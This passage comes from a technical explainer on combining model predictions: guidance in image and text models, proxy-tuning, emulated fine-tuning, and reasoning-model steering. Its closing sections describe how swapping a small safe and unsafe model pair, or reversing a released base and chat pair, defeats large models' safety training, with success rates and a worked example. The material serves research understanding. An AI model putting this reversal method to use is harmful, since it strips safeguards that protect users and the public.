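| Prompt 1 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 66.8 | 45.5 |
| Prompt 2 | 35.9 | 5.3 | 84.8 | 58.3 |
| Minimum | 43.2 | 28.4 | 79.1 | 57.2 |
| Product | 41.2 | 33.1 | 77.2 | 54.5 |
| Mixture | 37.5 | 3.9 | 75.0 | 49.7 |
| Maximum | 35.3 | 3.8 | 74.8 | 46.8 |

The product and the minimum beat the mixture in all four columns, but they beat the better prompt in only two. They helped most on questions that both prompts sometimes answered correctly. When one prompt was much better than the other, as with Qwen on school mathematics, the better prompt alone worked best.

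Most of these gains could come from the choice of rule rather than from working with whole texts. The clearest comparison is Phi-4 on word sorting, where the better prompt alone scored 26.2%. The product scored 26.2% token by token and 28.5% with ten drafts, and the minimum scored 26.6% and 29.0%. The uncertainty ranges overlap for both rules. Across tasks, runs that came closer to the whole-text target were mostly more accurate under the product and the minimum, but not under the mixture or the maximum. Skipping step 4 made almost no difference, so at ten drafts the improvement came mainly from the weights.

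Longer texts and more extreme targets are harder. *Power-SMC* (2026) applies the method to a single model's probabilities multiplied by themselves, and *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) tested it with the probabilities raised to the fourth power. Within 64 tokens, the weights of the 64 drafts had become so uneven that the set was worth only about eight equally weighted drafts, and by the end all the drafts descended from six openings. On competition mathematics with one Qwen model, the method scored 76.9%, compared with 77.0% for writing 16 separate answers and keeping the one with the highest average log-probability per token.

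The exact whole-text target can also be undesirable. Every additional token lowers a text's probability, so multiplying whole-text probabilities favours short replies. When Talwar and colleagues trained a base model to match the target closely, its answers became far too short. Gareev and colleagues found that, in open-ended writing by small models, normalising over whole texts usually gave shorter, more repetitive and less human-like text than normalising at each token. In these cases the error in the token-by-token rule is useful because it offsets the bias towards short texts.

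### Guidance in image models

Image generators combine predictions step by step as well, and the theory of what goes wrong is further advanced there. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it gradually until a picture remains. At each noise level $t$ it estimates the score, which is the direction of change that would raise the picture's log-probability fastest. Developers usually train the model to estimate this both with a prompt $z$ and without one. Classifier-free guidance adds a multiple of the difference:

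$$\nabla\log p_t(x\mid z)+w\,\bigl(\nabla\log p_t(x\mid z)-\nabla\log p_t(x)\bigr)$$

This is the steering rule with guidance strength $w$ in place of α. The prompted model is the one being steered, and the difference between its prompted and unprompted predictions is the steering difference. The intended result is a distribution over finished pictures:

$$p^{z,w}(x)\;\propto\;p(x\mid z)\left(\frac{p(x\mid z)}{p(x)}\right)^{w}$$

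The two formulas match for finished pictures but not for noisy ones. A noisy picture could have come from many clean ones, so its probability is a sum over all of them, just as a next-token probability is a sum over all continuations. Adding noise to the intended distribution therefore gives a different result from combining two distributions that already contain noise.

Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, proved that guidance misses the intended distribution, using data simple enough to analyse exactly. In one case, the data are points on a line and the two classes occupy separate intervals. Every point in the upper interval certainly belongs to the upper class, so the ratio in the formula is the same for all of them and guidance should change nothing. But as $w$ grows, nearly all samples crowd towards the end of the interval furthest from the other class,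 even if the model's scores are perfect.

In another case, the classes are overlapping bell curves centred on 1 and −1. With strong guidance towards the class centred on 1, almost all samples lie above $\sqrt{w}$. The peak of the intended distribution also moves outwards, but only about as fast as half the logarithm of $w$.

Errors in the scores make this worse. With separate intervals and strong guidance, a sample first overshoots the data and then returns, passing through a region where training examples are rare and the model's estimates can be poor. Chidambaram and colleagues constructed cases in which a nonzero score error, however small on average, prevents the return once $w$ is large enough, so nearly all samples end up outside the data. This shows that such failures can occur, though not that every model has them, and is consistent with the distorted pictures that image generators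 produce at high guidance strengths.

Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026), in *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, measured the shortfall on real image models. They proved that the intended distribution makes the best possible trade-off between matching the prompt and staying near the model's ordinary prompted pictures. For zebra pictures from one widely studied model, standard guidance fell short of this ideal at every strength they tested. Standard guidance also reduced variety: at a recommended setting of the FLUX.2 image generator, pictures of corgis in space all showed the same pose on a bicycle. The paper also points to a fix for image models that works like sequential Monte Carlo, weighting and resampling many attempts in parallel.

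Guidance has the same flaw in masked discrete diffusion models, which write text by filling in blanks in any order. He, Rojas and Tao (2025), in *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models*, solved the equations exactly for short texts, assuming perfect predictions. With one token, guidance produces exactly the intended distribution. With two tokens $x_1$ and $x_2$ it produces

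$$q(x_1,x_2)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{1}{c_{x_1}}+\frac{1}{d_{x_2}}\right)p^{z,w}(x_1,x_2)$$

Guidance divides by $c_{x_1}$ when it fills the second blank after $x_1$, and by $d_{x_2}$ when it fills the first blank after $x_2$. These numbers correspond to $Z_t in the physicist example, and there are two of them because the model can fill either blank first. They are never below 1, and they are largest where the prompted and unprompted predictions differ most. Guidance therefore gives too little probability to tokens that lead to disagreement, whereas the token-by-token product gives them too much.

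### Guarantees for whole texts

A safety guarantee proved for complete texts may not hold for a system that applies the same rule to each token. Suppose "a great guy" stood for a harmful reply that each of two models writes 7.5% of the time. The overlap between their distributions over whole texts is 0.325, so taking the minimum over whole texts guarantees that no reply becomes more than about 3.1 times as probable as in either model. The harmful reply then appears 23% of the time. Taking the minimum at each token instead produces it 75% of the time, and taking the product at each token produces it 90% of the time, even though neither model is hostile.

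The token-by-token guarantee is weaker because the overlaps at all steps multiply. In the example, the overlaps are 1 and 0.1, so the guarantee allows a tenfold increase, and the rule produces exactly that. Abstaining whenever the overlap at a single step is low would prevent this failure, but not an increase that builds up gradually over a long reply. A system could instead multiply the overlaps as it goes and stop when the product becomes too small, but it would abandon most long replies. Sequential Monte Carlo brings the result closer to the whole-text target, but with a limited number of drafts it does not restore the guarantee.

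Steering methods have a similar weakness when their justification is derived for whole replies but they are applied one token at a time, as in emulated fine-tuning. The derivation is a good reason to try the formula, but it can't establish how often the combined system will write something harmful. Tests of the system's actual replies can establish this, because those replies reflect any error the token-by-token rule introduces. The results may not carry over to much longer replies or a higher steering strength, since either can widen the gap between combining at each token and combining whole texts.

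## Proxy-tuning: a small tuned model steers a large one

Tuning a large language model takes a lot of computing power and requires access to its weights. Proxy-tuning is a substitute that takes less computing power. A developer tunes a small model, measures how the tuning changed its predictions, and adds that difference to the predictions of the large model, which is left unchanged. The method is called proxy-tuning because the small model is tuned in place of the large one.

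### Subtracting a toxic model

Liu, Sap and colleagues introduced the method in *DEXPERTS* (2021) to stop GPT-2 from producing abuse when continuing harmless text. They tuned one copy of GPT-2 on about 160,000 online comments that at least half of the human raters had marked as toxic, and another on about 1.4 million comments that no rater had marked as toxic. They then applied the steering rule by subtracting the toxic copy's logits from the non-toxic copy's, multiplying the difference by α, and adding the result to the original GPT-2's logits.

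Both copies pick up the slang and the topics of online comments. Subtracting one from the other cancels most of what they share and leaves the toxicity. In the paper's illustration, the text so far is "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The toxic copy gives "her" a higher probability than "his", so the subtraction makes "her" less likely.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 10,000 harmless prompts with α = 2. They generated 25 short continuations for each prompt and counted the prompts for which an automatic classifier rated at least one continuation toxic. They also used a larger GPT-2 model to measure perplexity, which is how unexpected a text is to a language model. Fluent text usually has low perplexity.

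| What wrote the text | Prompts with a toxic continuation, % | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 52.0 | 25.5 |
| Non-toxic copy alone | 46.4 | 40.6 |
| GPT-2 Large, subtracting only a toxic copy | 19.1 | 52.0 |
| GPT-2 Large steered by two large copies | 12.8 | 32.4 |
| GPT-2 Large steered by two medium copies | 12.5 | 32.5 |
| GPT-2 Large steered by two small copies | 11.8 | 38.2 |

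The non-toxic copy was hardly better than GPT-2 when it wrote alone, so most of the improvement comes from the contrast between the two copies. Using copies with 124 million parameters each instead of 774 million did not weaken the effect on toxicity, but it made the text less fluent. Tuning the copies on only about 650 comments took about three minutes on one graphics processor, and they still reduced toxicity about as much as the best earlier method.

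Human raters saw a smaller difference. They judged the steered text less toxic than GPT-2's only 10% more often than they judged it more toxic, and they rated the two equally fluent. The two results are compatible because the raters compared randomly chosen continuations, most of them presumably harmless, while the classifier result was based on the worst of 25.

The method also worked on GPT-3 Ada, whose weights the team did not have. OpenAI's interface at the time showed the model's 100 most probable tokens at each step, and steering within that list cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1%.

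Before adding the steering difference, Liu and colleagues kept only GPT-2's most likely tokens, which together held 90% of its probability. The small copies could therefore reorder these tokens but could not add others.

The sign of α determines the direction of steering. In a test with copies tuned on positive and negative film reviews, 94% of continuations of neutral prompts were positive at α = 3.2, compared with 4% at α = −3.2. An attacker can reverse safety training in the same way.

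### Why the difference acts as a reward

The steering rule also follows from a common description of tuning. Suppose a trainer has a reward function $r(y)$ that scores every complete reply $y$ to some prompt. The trainer wants a tuned model $q$ that earns high rewards without straying far from the untuned model $p$. A standard way to write this goal is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\bigl[r(y)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

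The first term is the average reward of replies drawn from $q$. The second is a penalty for moving away from $p$, and the number β sets its size. The best possible $q$ is

$$q^{*}(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, one can replace $r(y)$ in the goal by $\beta\log\bigl(Z\,q^{*}(y)/p(y)\bigr)$, which is the same quantity. The terms in $p$ cancel, and the goal becomes

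$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^{*})$$

Only the KL divergence depends on $q$, and it is smallest, at zero, when $q$ equals $q^{*}$.

The same equation gives the reward when both models are known:

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{q^{*}(y)}{p(y)}+\beta\log Z$$

The last term is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The log-ratio of the tuned to the untuned model therefore ranks replies as the reward does. If each token counts as a whole reply and β is 1, the changes that safety training made to the three logits in the example with models B and C are such rewards.

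Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* that this works for any tuned model, even one trained without a reward. One can always define the reward as the log-ratio, and the tuned model is then the best possible one for that reward. The reward therefore describes everything that tuning changed, including unwanted side effects.

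The next step is to give this reward to a different model. If a large untuned model $P$ were tuned on it with a penalty β′, the result would be

$$\hat P(y)\;\propto\;P(y)\left(\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right)^{\beta/\beta'}$$

This is the steering rule with α = β/β′. A steering strength of α = 1 imitates tuning with the original penalty, and α = 2 imitates tuning with half that penalty. The derivation applies to whole replies, but Mitchell and colleagues normalise at each token, which has the consequences described in the previous section.

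### Knowledge from one size, manners from another

Mitchell and colleagues call the method emulated fine-tuning and use it to study what a model gains from its size at each stage of training. A model first learns to predict text, in a long stage called pretraining, and later learns to answer requests, in fine-tuning. Developers normally do both stages at the same model size, but the formula lets a researcher combine a large model's pretraining with a small model's fine-tuning, or the reverse.

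The paper illustrates the method with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model answers with a place, as the user wanted, but gets the city wrong. The small untuned model spreads its probability over places and the year of birth, so the ratio of the tuned model's probabilities to the untuned model's favours places over years. The large untuned model can produce the right city but might give the year instead. Multiplying its probabilities by the ratio produces the right city.

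The experiments used Llama-1, Llama-2 and Falcon models with 7 billion to 180 billion parameters. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in answers to 512 prompts and estimated how likely a critical user was to be satisfied. A large untuned model steered by a small pair closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and large tuned models. A small untuned model steered by a large pair gained more in helpfulness. These results support a common view that models get most of their knowledge from pretraining and most of their style of response from fine-tuning.

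The factual scores are noisy, however. GPT-4 found errors in about half of a sample of 100 answers, and paid human raters agreed with it on whether an answer contained any error only 61% of the time. The researchers then checked 30 of the disagreements themselves and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

A further experiment bears directly on safety. Mitchell and colleagues tuned one 7-billion-parameter model purely for helpfulness and another purely for harmlessness, and mixed their two rewards with a weight λ:

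$$r_\lambda(y)=\lambda\,r_{\text{help}}(y)+(1-\lambda)\,r_{\text{safe}}(y)$$

Raising λ made the answers steadily more helpful and more often harmful. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter untuned model with a 70-billion-parameter one reduced the harm that came with a given level of helpfulness. A developer normally sets this balance during training, but here whoever runs the models can change it for every request without retraining.

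The ratios can be badly estimated for rare tokens, so Mitchell and colleagues tried applying the large model's correction only to the tokens that the small tuned model gave the highest probability. This had a small and inconsistent effect. Factual errors per answer went from 0.300 to 0.289, 0.352 or 0.348, depending on the cut-off.

### Steering Llama-2

In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) ran the most complete test of how well steering replaces tuning. They steered the untuned Llama-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters (13B and 70B), using the difference between the 7B chat model, which Meta had tuned to follow instructions and avoid harm, and its untuned version. They left α at 1 and compared the results with Meta's own 13B and 70B chat models. Llama-2 dates from 2023, so these models are several generations old.

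| Result in % | Preferred answers | School maths | Toxic continuations | Truthfulness, multiple choice | True and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B chat model alone | 82.5 | 23.0 | 0.0 | 55.9 | 81.3 |
| 13B untuned | 2.1 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| 13B steered | 83.4 | 26.4 | 0.1 | 57.4 | 82.0 |
| 13B chat model | 87.3 | 32.4 | 0.0 | 61.6 | 80.4 |
| 70B untuned | 3.7 | 9.6 | 67.4 | 42.3 | 53.9 |
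| 70B steered | 88.0 | 32.0 | 0.0 | 59.2 | 85.1 |
| 70B chat model | 90.4 | 51.8 | 0.0 | 68.3 | 79.6 |

The first column shows how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answer to one from an older OpenAI model. The toxicity figures come from ToxiGen, a test that gives the model a list of hateful sentences about a group of people and checks whether the model adds another. The untuned models did so in 67% to 70% of cases. Steering reduced this to zero or almost zero at both model sizes.

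According to the paper, steering closed an average of 91% of the gap between the untuned and the directly tuned model at 13B, and 88% at 70B. The results varied widely by task. Judging by the table, steering at 70B closed 97% of the gap in preferred answers and 100% in toxicity, but only 53% in school mathematics and 65% in multiple-choice questions. It closed more than 100% on the open questions in the last column, which raises the average. The average for the other four tasks is about 79%.

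Steering worked less well for programming. Liu and colleagues steered the same large models with a 7B model tuned on Python code. The 13B model's success rate on one benchmark rose from 33.7% to 65.7%, but the small code model scored 68.9% by itself. In three of four comparisons, the small model alone did better than the large model it steered. The larger models' general pretraining apparently added little once the small model had specialised in code.

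With models tuned for a single task, the results were closer to direct tuning. A 7B model tuned on trivia questions raised the 70B model from 45.2% to 62.7%, compared with 63.1% for direct tuning. In the mathematics version, the training examples all marked the final answer with four hash signs, a format an untuned model would hardly ever use. More than 99.7% of the steered model's answers used it. Without the candidate filter from the toxicity experiments, a pair of small models can make a large model write tokens it would otherwise almost never choose.

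The steered 70B model was moderately slower than the chat model, taking about one and a half times as long when the three models ran one after another. An early version that ran them in parallel took about as long as the chat model, but used three graphics processors instead of one. Mitchell and colleagues also sped up generation by having the small tuned model draft several tokens, which the larger system then checked together. On one set of questions, this raised the speed from about 6 to 15 tokens per second without changing the output.

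### Whether steering equals tuning

Steering would reproduce direct tuning exactly if tuning changed the large model's log-probabilities by the same amounts as the small model's, apart from a constant shared by all tokens. This condition does not hold for Llama-2, because the steered and directly tuned models differ, and the steered model sometimes does better. On open questions that invite common misconceptions, 92.3% of the steered 70B model's answers were true, compared with 85.8% for the directly tuned chat model. Its answers were slightly less informative, at 92.8% against 93.8%.

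Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights can damage what it learned in pretraining, while steering leaves that knowledge intact. This may be part of the explanation, but it fits the multiple-choice results badly. The chat model scored 68.3% on those questions, which come from the same collection, and the steered model scored 59.2%. If direct tuning had simply erased knowledge, the chat model should have done worse on both kinds of question.

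The steered model may also have inherited the small model's caution. Calling a claim a common myth, or declining to answer, avoids many false statements without requiring more knowledge. The 7B chat model gave true and informative answers 81.3% of the time, more often than the 13B and 70B chat models. Increasing α made the answers steadily more truthful, but informativeness peaked at α = 0.4, perhaps because stronger steering made the model decline more questions. Unlike the untuned models, the chat models also received an instruction to be honest and harmless, so the steering difference included the effects of both the instruction and the tuning.

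The changed tokens suggest that steering affects style more than knowledge. Steering changed the most probable token at 14% to 25% of positions, depending on the test, and most often near the start of an answer. At the other positions, the difference between the two small models' outputs was too small to displace the large model's top token. The words that gained the most probability included "Here", "Additionally" and "While", often in phrases used to introduce a list or question an assumption. In mathematics, the chosen tokens gained more than twice as much probability on the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up the calculation, as on the right, where it gives the result.

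Since steering and direct tuning produce different behaviour, safety results for one, good or bad, may not hold for the other.

### Choosing among whole continuations

The reward can also guide a large model without changing any of its probabilities. In *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the large model writes several continuations, and the small pair is used only to choose between them. The log-ratio of a text is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so the small models can score an unfinished reply. In theory, if the small model is perfectly tuned, this running total indicates how much the text so far has raised the expected final reward.

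The search keeps a few drafts, say four. The large model extends each draft with four different short chunks of text, which gives 16 candidates. The small tuned and untuned models then score each candidate from its beginning, and the software keeps the four with the highest log-ratio. This continues until the replies are complete, and the best one becomes the output.

The models do not need a shared vocabulary, because the small ones only read finished text. The method also doesn't need the large model's probabilities, so it works through an ordinary commercial interface. The small pair has less power than it does under the steering rule. If the software keeps one draft and the large model generates $K$ continuations, a chunk that the large model generates with probability $p$ can be chosen with probability at most $Kp$. This limit loosens as more chunks follow, but a chunk that the large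 model never generates cannot appear.

With a tuned 124-million-parameter GPT-2 as the guide, the search produced better summaries than token-by-token steering. Steering was better at making film reviews positive, provided that Zhou and colleagues chose the best α. They suspect that swapping individual words is enough to change a review's tone, while a good summary depends on longer passages.

A harder test used 805 varied instructions and measured how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred a model's answer to its own, with a correction for length. Searching with a pair of 7B models that each scored only about 10% raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 34.4% to 37.9% and GPT-3.5 from 16.0% to 20.1%. Where the vocabularies allowed a comparison, token-by-token steering mostly scored between the small and the large model. The gains from searching are modest, but the guiding pair was much weaker than most of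 the models it improved. All these tests measured preferences, and Zhou and colleagues left open whether the method helps with questions that have a right answer.

### Reasoning models

Later work tried token-by-token steering on such questions using reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, often checking their steps and starting again. Developers train these models either with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers or on the written reasoning of a stronger model.

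*RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) first examines how much reinforcement learning changes a model's choice of words. The researchers fed a trained 32B model's solutions to mathematics problems, token by token, to the untuned version. At more than 95% of positions, the untuned model's most probable token was the one the trained model had written. The differences clustered at words a model uses to check a result or try another approach. If training mainly adds such habits, the difference between a small model's outputs before and after training might supply them to a large model.

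They then steered the untuned Qwen2.5-32B with pairs of three sizes. Each pair consisted of a model before and after reinforcement learning.

| Correct answers in % | Mathematics problems (MATH500) | Olympiad problems | Competition exam (AIME 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B untuned | 68.6 | 33.1 | 3.3 |
| Steered by a 1.5B pair | 73.7 | 36.7 | 12.5 |
| Steered by a 7B pair | 79.0 | 41.7 | 16.4 |
| Steered by a 14B pair | 80.7 | 43.5 | 18.3 |
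| 32B after reinforcement learning | 81.3 | 44.9 | 27.6 |

The 14B pair closed 95% of the gap on the first set of problems and 62% on the competition exam. The 1.5B pair closed about 40% on both, though it was trained with a different prompt from the one used here, which may have reduced its gains. The untuned model's scores come from always choosing the most probable token, while the other scores are averages over 32 sampled answers, so the gains are not perfectly comparable.

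Steering with a much smaller model recovers less. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) guided the same 32B model with a 1.5B reasoning model trained on the outputs of the large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Averaged over six tests of mathematics, science and programming, the small model scored 33.1% alone, the large one 35.0%, and the two together 42.5%. A 32B model trained directly on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 60.2%, so steering closed only about 30% of the gap between it and the unsteered 32B model.

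The combination sometimes solved problems that neither model could solve alone. For one question about a polynomial, the small model answered 100 and the large model 55. The steered model expressed doubt about its intermediate results several times before reaching the correct answer, 15. Inserting the word "Wait" to force longer answers did not have this effect and often led the large model to repeat itself. But steering also sometimes caused the model to report contradictions that weren't there or fail to recover from a wrong assumption.

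Zhang and colleagues also steered a 32B model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 and was already good at reasoning. They used two versions of a 1.5B model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. The 32B model's score rose from 45.8% to 47.5% on the 2024 competition exam and from 35.0% to 37.9% on the 2025 one, although the tuned 1.5B model scored only 30.0% and 23.8% by itself. Each exam has 30 problems, so the gain was between half a problem and one problem per attempt, on average. This is weak evidence that a small pair can still improve a strong reasoning model.

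*ProxyThinker* (2025) applies the rule to models that answer questions about images. The rule can also be used with models that don't produce text. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) applies it to image generators, taking the difference between a small model's scores before and after reinforcement learning and adding it to the score of a larger model.

The minimum size of the pair depends on the behaviour. *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (2025) used small models to control how far a 72B model relies on a supplied document that conflicts with what the model learned in training. Small models with 0.5B and 1.5B parameters had little effect, while a 3B model worked as well as a 7B one.

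### When the models know different things

*Improving Proxy Transfer via Intermediate Proxy Tuning* (2026) reports that proxy-tuning can perform worse than either the large model or the small tuned model alone when the two models' pretrained knowledge differs greatly.

An invented example shows one way this can happen. A question has two possible answers. The large model gives the right one a probability of 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The small model was trained on more text about the subject and gives it 90% before tuning, or 9 to 1. Tuning on other material lowers this to 75%, or 3 to 1. Both the large model and the small tuned model still give the right answer the higher probability. But the steering difference contains only the change from tuning, not the small model's knowledge of the subject, so it divides the large model's odds by 3. The combined odds are 0.5 to 1, and the probability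 of the right answer falls to 33%.

The proposed fix uses an intermediate model to help tune the small model, so that what it learns transfers better. Training doesn't require the large model, which suits people who can only access it later, over a network. Across language modelling, topic classification and question answering, this method improved accuracy by up to 5% and lowered perplexity by up to 6 points compared with ordinary proxy-tuning.

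*CPT* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related mismatch in ordinary proxy-tuning, which trains the small model to give good answers alone but then uses its output as one term in a sum. CPT computes the full sum during training, with the large model and the untuned small model held fixed, and adjusts the small model until the sum gives good answers. The small model then learns only what the large one lacks. However, the large model also has to process the training examples, which can be expensive through a paid interface. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) adds that α should be similar in training and in use, and that giving the large model too much weight in training can cause the small one to pick up the large model's errors or learn little from the examples.

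Steering can work even when the small and large models come from different families. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) combined models byte by byte, using a pair of 1B OLMo 2 models to steer the 8B Llama 3.1, which has a different developer and tokenizer. The steered model consistently beat both the untuned Llama and the small tuned model. Zhang and colleagues likewise used their Qwen guide on three large models from other families, after matching each token to the most similarly spelled one, and all three improved at mathematics. Success seems to depend on whether the small pair's change suits the large model at the points where it applies, and a shared developer is only a rough sign of that.

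Lack of access to probabilities is the more common obstacle. Liu and colleagues (2024) steered GPT-3.5 using only its top five log-probabilities, but had to limit the test to the first letter of multiple-choice answers about recent news. A 7B model trained on relevant articles raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. *KnowProxy* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) does not use probabilities, because large models often do not provide them. It prompts the large model to write out its knowledge and trains the small model on that text.

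### Suppressing knowledge of later events

The same formula can make a large model act as if it knew less. Merchant and Levy used it this way for financial forecasts, tuning one small model on material to keep and the other on material to forget.

Their main test began with 294 large American company takeovers. They kept only the 41 for which the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 usually named the acquired company and the 4B version usually did not. This selection was necessary because a small model that already gives a fact correctly changes little when tuned on that fact, so the steering difference is almost zero. They then asked the 27B model which companies the buyer might want to acquire, as of the end of the year before each deal. Steering made it name the actual target significantly less often.

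The large model lost little else. Its score on a broad general-knowledge exam fell from 77.9% to 77.6% with α = 2. The variant that blocks a fixed number of tokens at each step lowered the score more, to 75.1% when it blocked 250. On a separate benchmark for removing news articles from a model's memory, tables of three-token sequences were better than small language models at preventing word-for-word repetition, but slightly worse at suppressing the facts when a question used different wording.

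It is easier to make a model forget the name of a takeover target than to remove the influence of that knowledge on its forecasts. A second experiment came closer to testing the harder task by asking the 27B model to pick two stocks in each of several industries. The fortunes of Southwest and United Airlines had reversed, but the model's choices still reflected their earlier reputations. Merchant and Levy tuned one small model on reports from 2014 to 2016, as the material to forget, and the other on reports from 2022 to 2024. The steered model's choices shifted towards the recent record. This removed an outdated impression, but a fair test of past forecasts requires removing the newer one, along with all other knowledge of what happened after the forecast date. The small models can only help suppress what their tuning covered, and later events can affect a forecast in ways that nobody thought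 to include.

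## The same arithmetic used against safety training

Proxy-tuning also works in reverse. An attacker who swaps the two small models pushes the large one towards whatever safety training suppressed.

Suppose a large model with safety training opens its reply with "Sure" 5% of the time, "Sorry" 85% and "Well" 10%. In the small pair from the earlier example, going from model B, which has safety training, back to model C multiplies the probability of "Sure" by 12, "Sorry" by 0.4 and "Well" by 0.5. Applying these factors to the large model's probabilities and normalising gives 61%, 34% and 5%, so the large model now usually opens by agreeing instead of refusing.

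### Why the first words matter most

Measurements suggest that the steering has to overcome the large model's safety training mainly at the start of a harmful answer, even if the answer runs to hundreds of tokens.

In *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared safety-trained Llama-2 models with a copy retrained to comply with harmful requests. They gave the models the same question and partial answer, then measured the KL divergence between their next-token distributions. Across 500 samples, the divergence was highest at the start and fell as the answer grew. The safe and unsafe models also shared more than half of their ten most probable tokens, and this share rose with length. A safe model tends to refuse at first, but once a harmful answer has begun, it predicts much the same continuation as an unsafe one.

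*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern between safety-trained models and their untuned versions. The 7B Llama-2 chat model began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the untuned model start with a refusal, its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the refusal's wording. The opening words alone can account for much of what looks like safety. Conversely, when the researchers began the chat model's reply with five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to write harmful content in 42.1% of tests, and in 57.0% with 40 tokens.

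Qi and colleagues trace this to the training examples. People who write model refusals don't normally begin by helping and then stop halfway. Once a model reliably opens with a refusal, its own replies rarely contain a harmful opening for further training to correct. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that the later words of a refusal are easy to predict from the earlier ones, so the model learns little from them. The pattern extends to diffusion models that write text, where *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) reports that the tokens chosen for the first positions substantially affect whether the reply is safe.

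The difference between the safe and unsafe small models steers the large model most strongly early in the answer, when the large model either refuses or starts to comply. Later, the ratio of the two small models' probabilities approaches 1, and the text comes mostly from the large model's own predictions.

### Weak-to-strong jailbreaking

Jailbreaking means getting a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. Zhao and colleagues, who first released their paper as a preprint in January 2024, did this by steering a large safety-trained model with a small safety-trained model and a retrained, unsafe copy of it. They tested five open models from three organisations on two sets of harmful requests. The results on the larger set, AdvBench, were as follows:

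| Large model | Complied before the attack, % | Complied under attack, % | Harm rating under attack | Harm rating of the small unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B | 1.3 | 99.4 | 3.84 | 3.47 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.2 | 99.2 | 4.07 | 3.47 |
| Vicuna 13B | 85.0 | 100.0 | 4.23 | 3.47 |
| InternLM 20B | 92.1 | 100.0 | 4.54 | 3.87 |
| Baichuan2 13B | 67.7 | 99.2 | 4.21 | 3.51 |

GPT-4 gave the harm ratings, and it rated unattacked Llama-2 at about 1. The second set of requests gave similar results, with compliance of 99% to 100%.

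The figure of more than 99% is less impressive for Vicuna, InternLM and Baichuan2, which already complied with most requests before the attack. Only the two Llama-2 models were substantially resistant. The small unsafe models also complied with 96.5% to 99.6% of AdvBench requests on their own, so adding the large model raised compliance only slightly. It did make the answers more harmful, at least as judged by GPT-4.

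The attack depended heavily on the small unsafe model. When Zhao and colleagues replaced it with an untuned base model, success against Llama-2 fell to between 35% and 40%. But with a retrained model of only 1.3 billion parameters, the attack still succeeded against the 70B model in 74.0% of cases.

In *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration*, Lu, Guo and Kong (2026) test more cleanly whether the large model's ability survives the steering, because their questions had right answers. They took a 70B Llama model that other researchers had trained to refuse mathematics, and used a pair of 8B models to steer it away from refusing. The steered model answered 56% of mid-level competition problems correctly, compared with 52% for the 70B model without the refusal training. The 8B model without that training answered only 37% correctly, so the steered model was clearly drawing on the large model's skill.

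Lu and colleagues also repeated the attack on newer models. The original method succeeded less than 30% of the time against gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI with more advanced safety training. But a different rule for combining the same kinds of models succeeded about as often as the small unaligned model did alone.

As a defence, Zhao and colleagues trained the 13B Llama-2 model to give known harmful answers a lower probability. This barely affected its score in school mathematics. The success rate of attacks that only change how tokens are sampled fell by 20 to 40 percentage points. The success rate of their own attack fell by only 5 to 10 points according to the results section, though the paper's introduction says 20%. Even with the larger reduction, their attack would still succeed about four times out of five.

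### Reversing a released pair

Developers of open models often publish a base model together with its safety-trained version. *Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that such a pair is enough to reverse the safety training, with no retrained helper. The method steers the base model away from its safety-trained version.

Steering C away from B at a strength of 1 applies the factor of 12 to C itself, which raises "Sure" from 60% to 98%. More thorough safety training leaves a larger difference to reverse. If it had cut "Sure" to 1% instead of 5%, the factor would have been 60. The reversal imitates training the base model to score as badly as possible on the reward that the log-ratio represents.

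Zhou and colleagues tested four pairs of 7B models on three collections of user questions, each split into harmless and harmful ones, and used two automatic classifiers to judge the replies. The reversal had the highest rate of harmful replies in 43 of the 48 comparisons. All five exceptions came from the classifier that sees only the reply, not the question. The table gives averages over all questions, including the harmless ones, so its rates are not comparable with those for weak-to-strong jailbreaking. In every column, the researchers instructed the model to behave maliciously.

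| Harmful replies in % | Safety-trained model | Base model | Base model contrasted with itself | Base model steered away from the safety-trained one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 pair | 5.5 | 19.5 | 26.4 | 32.0 |
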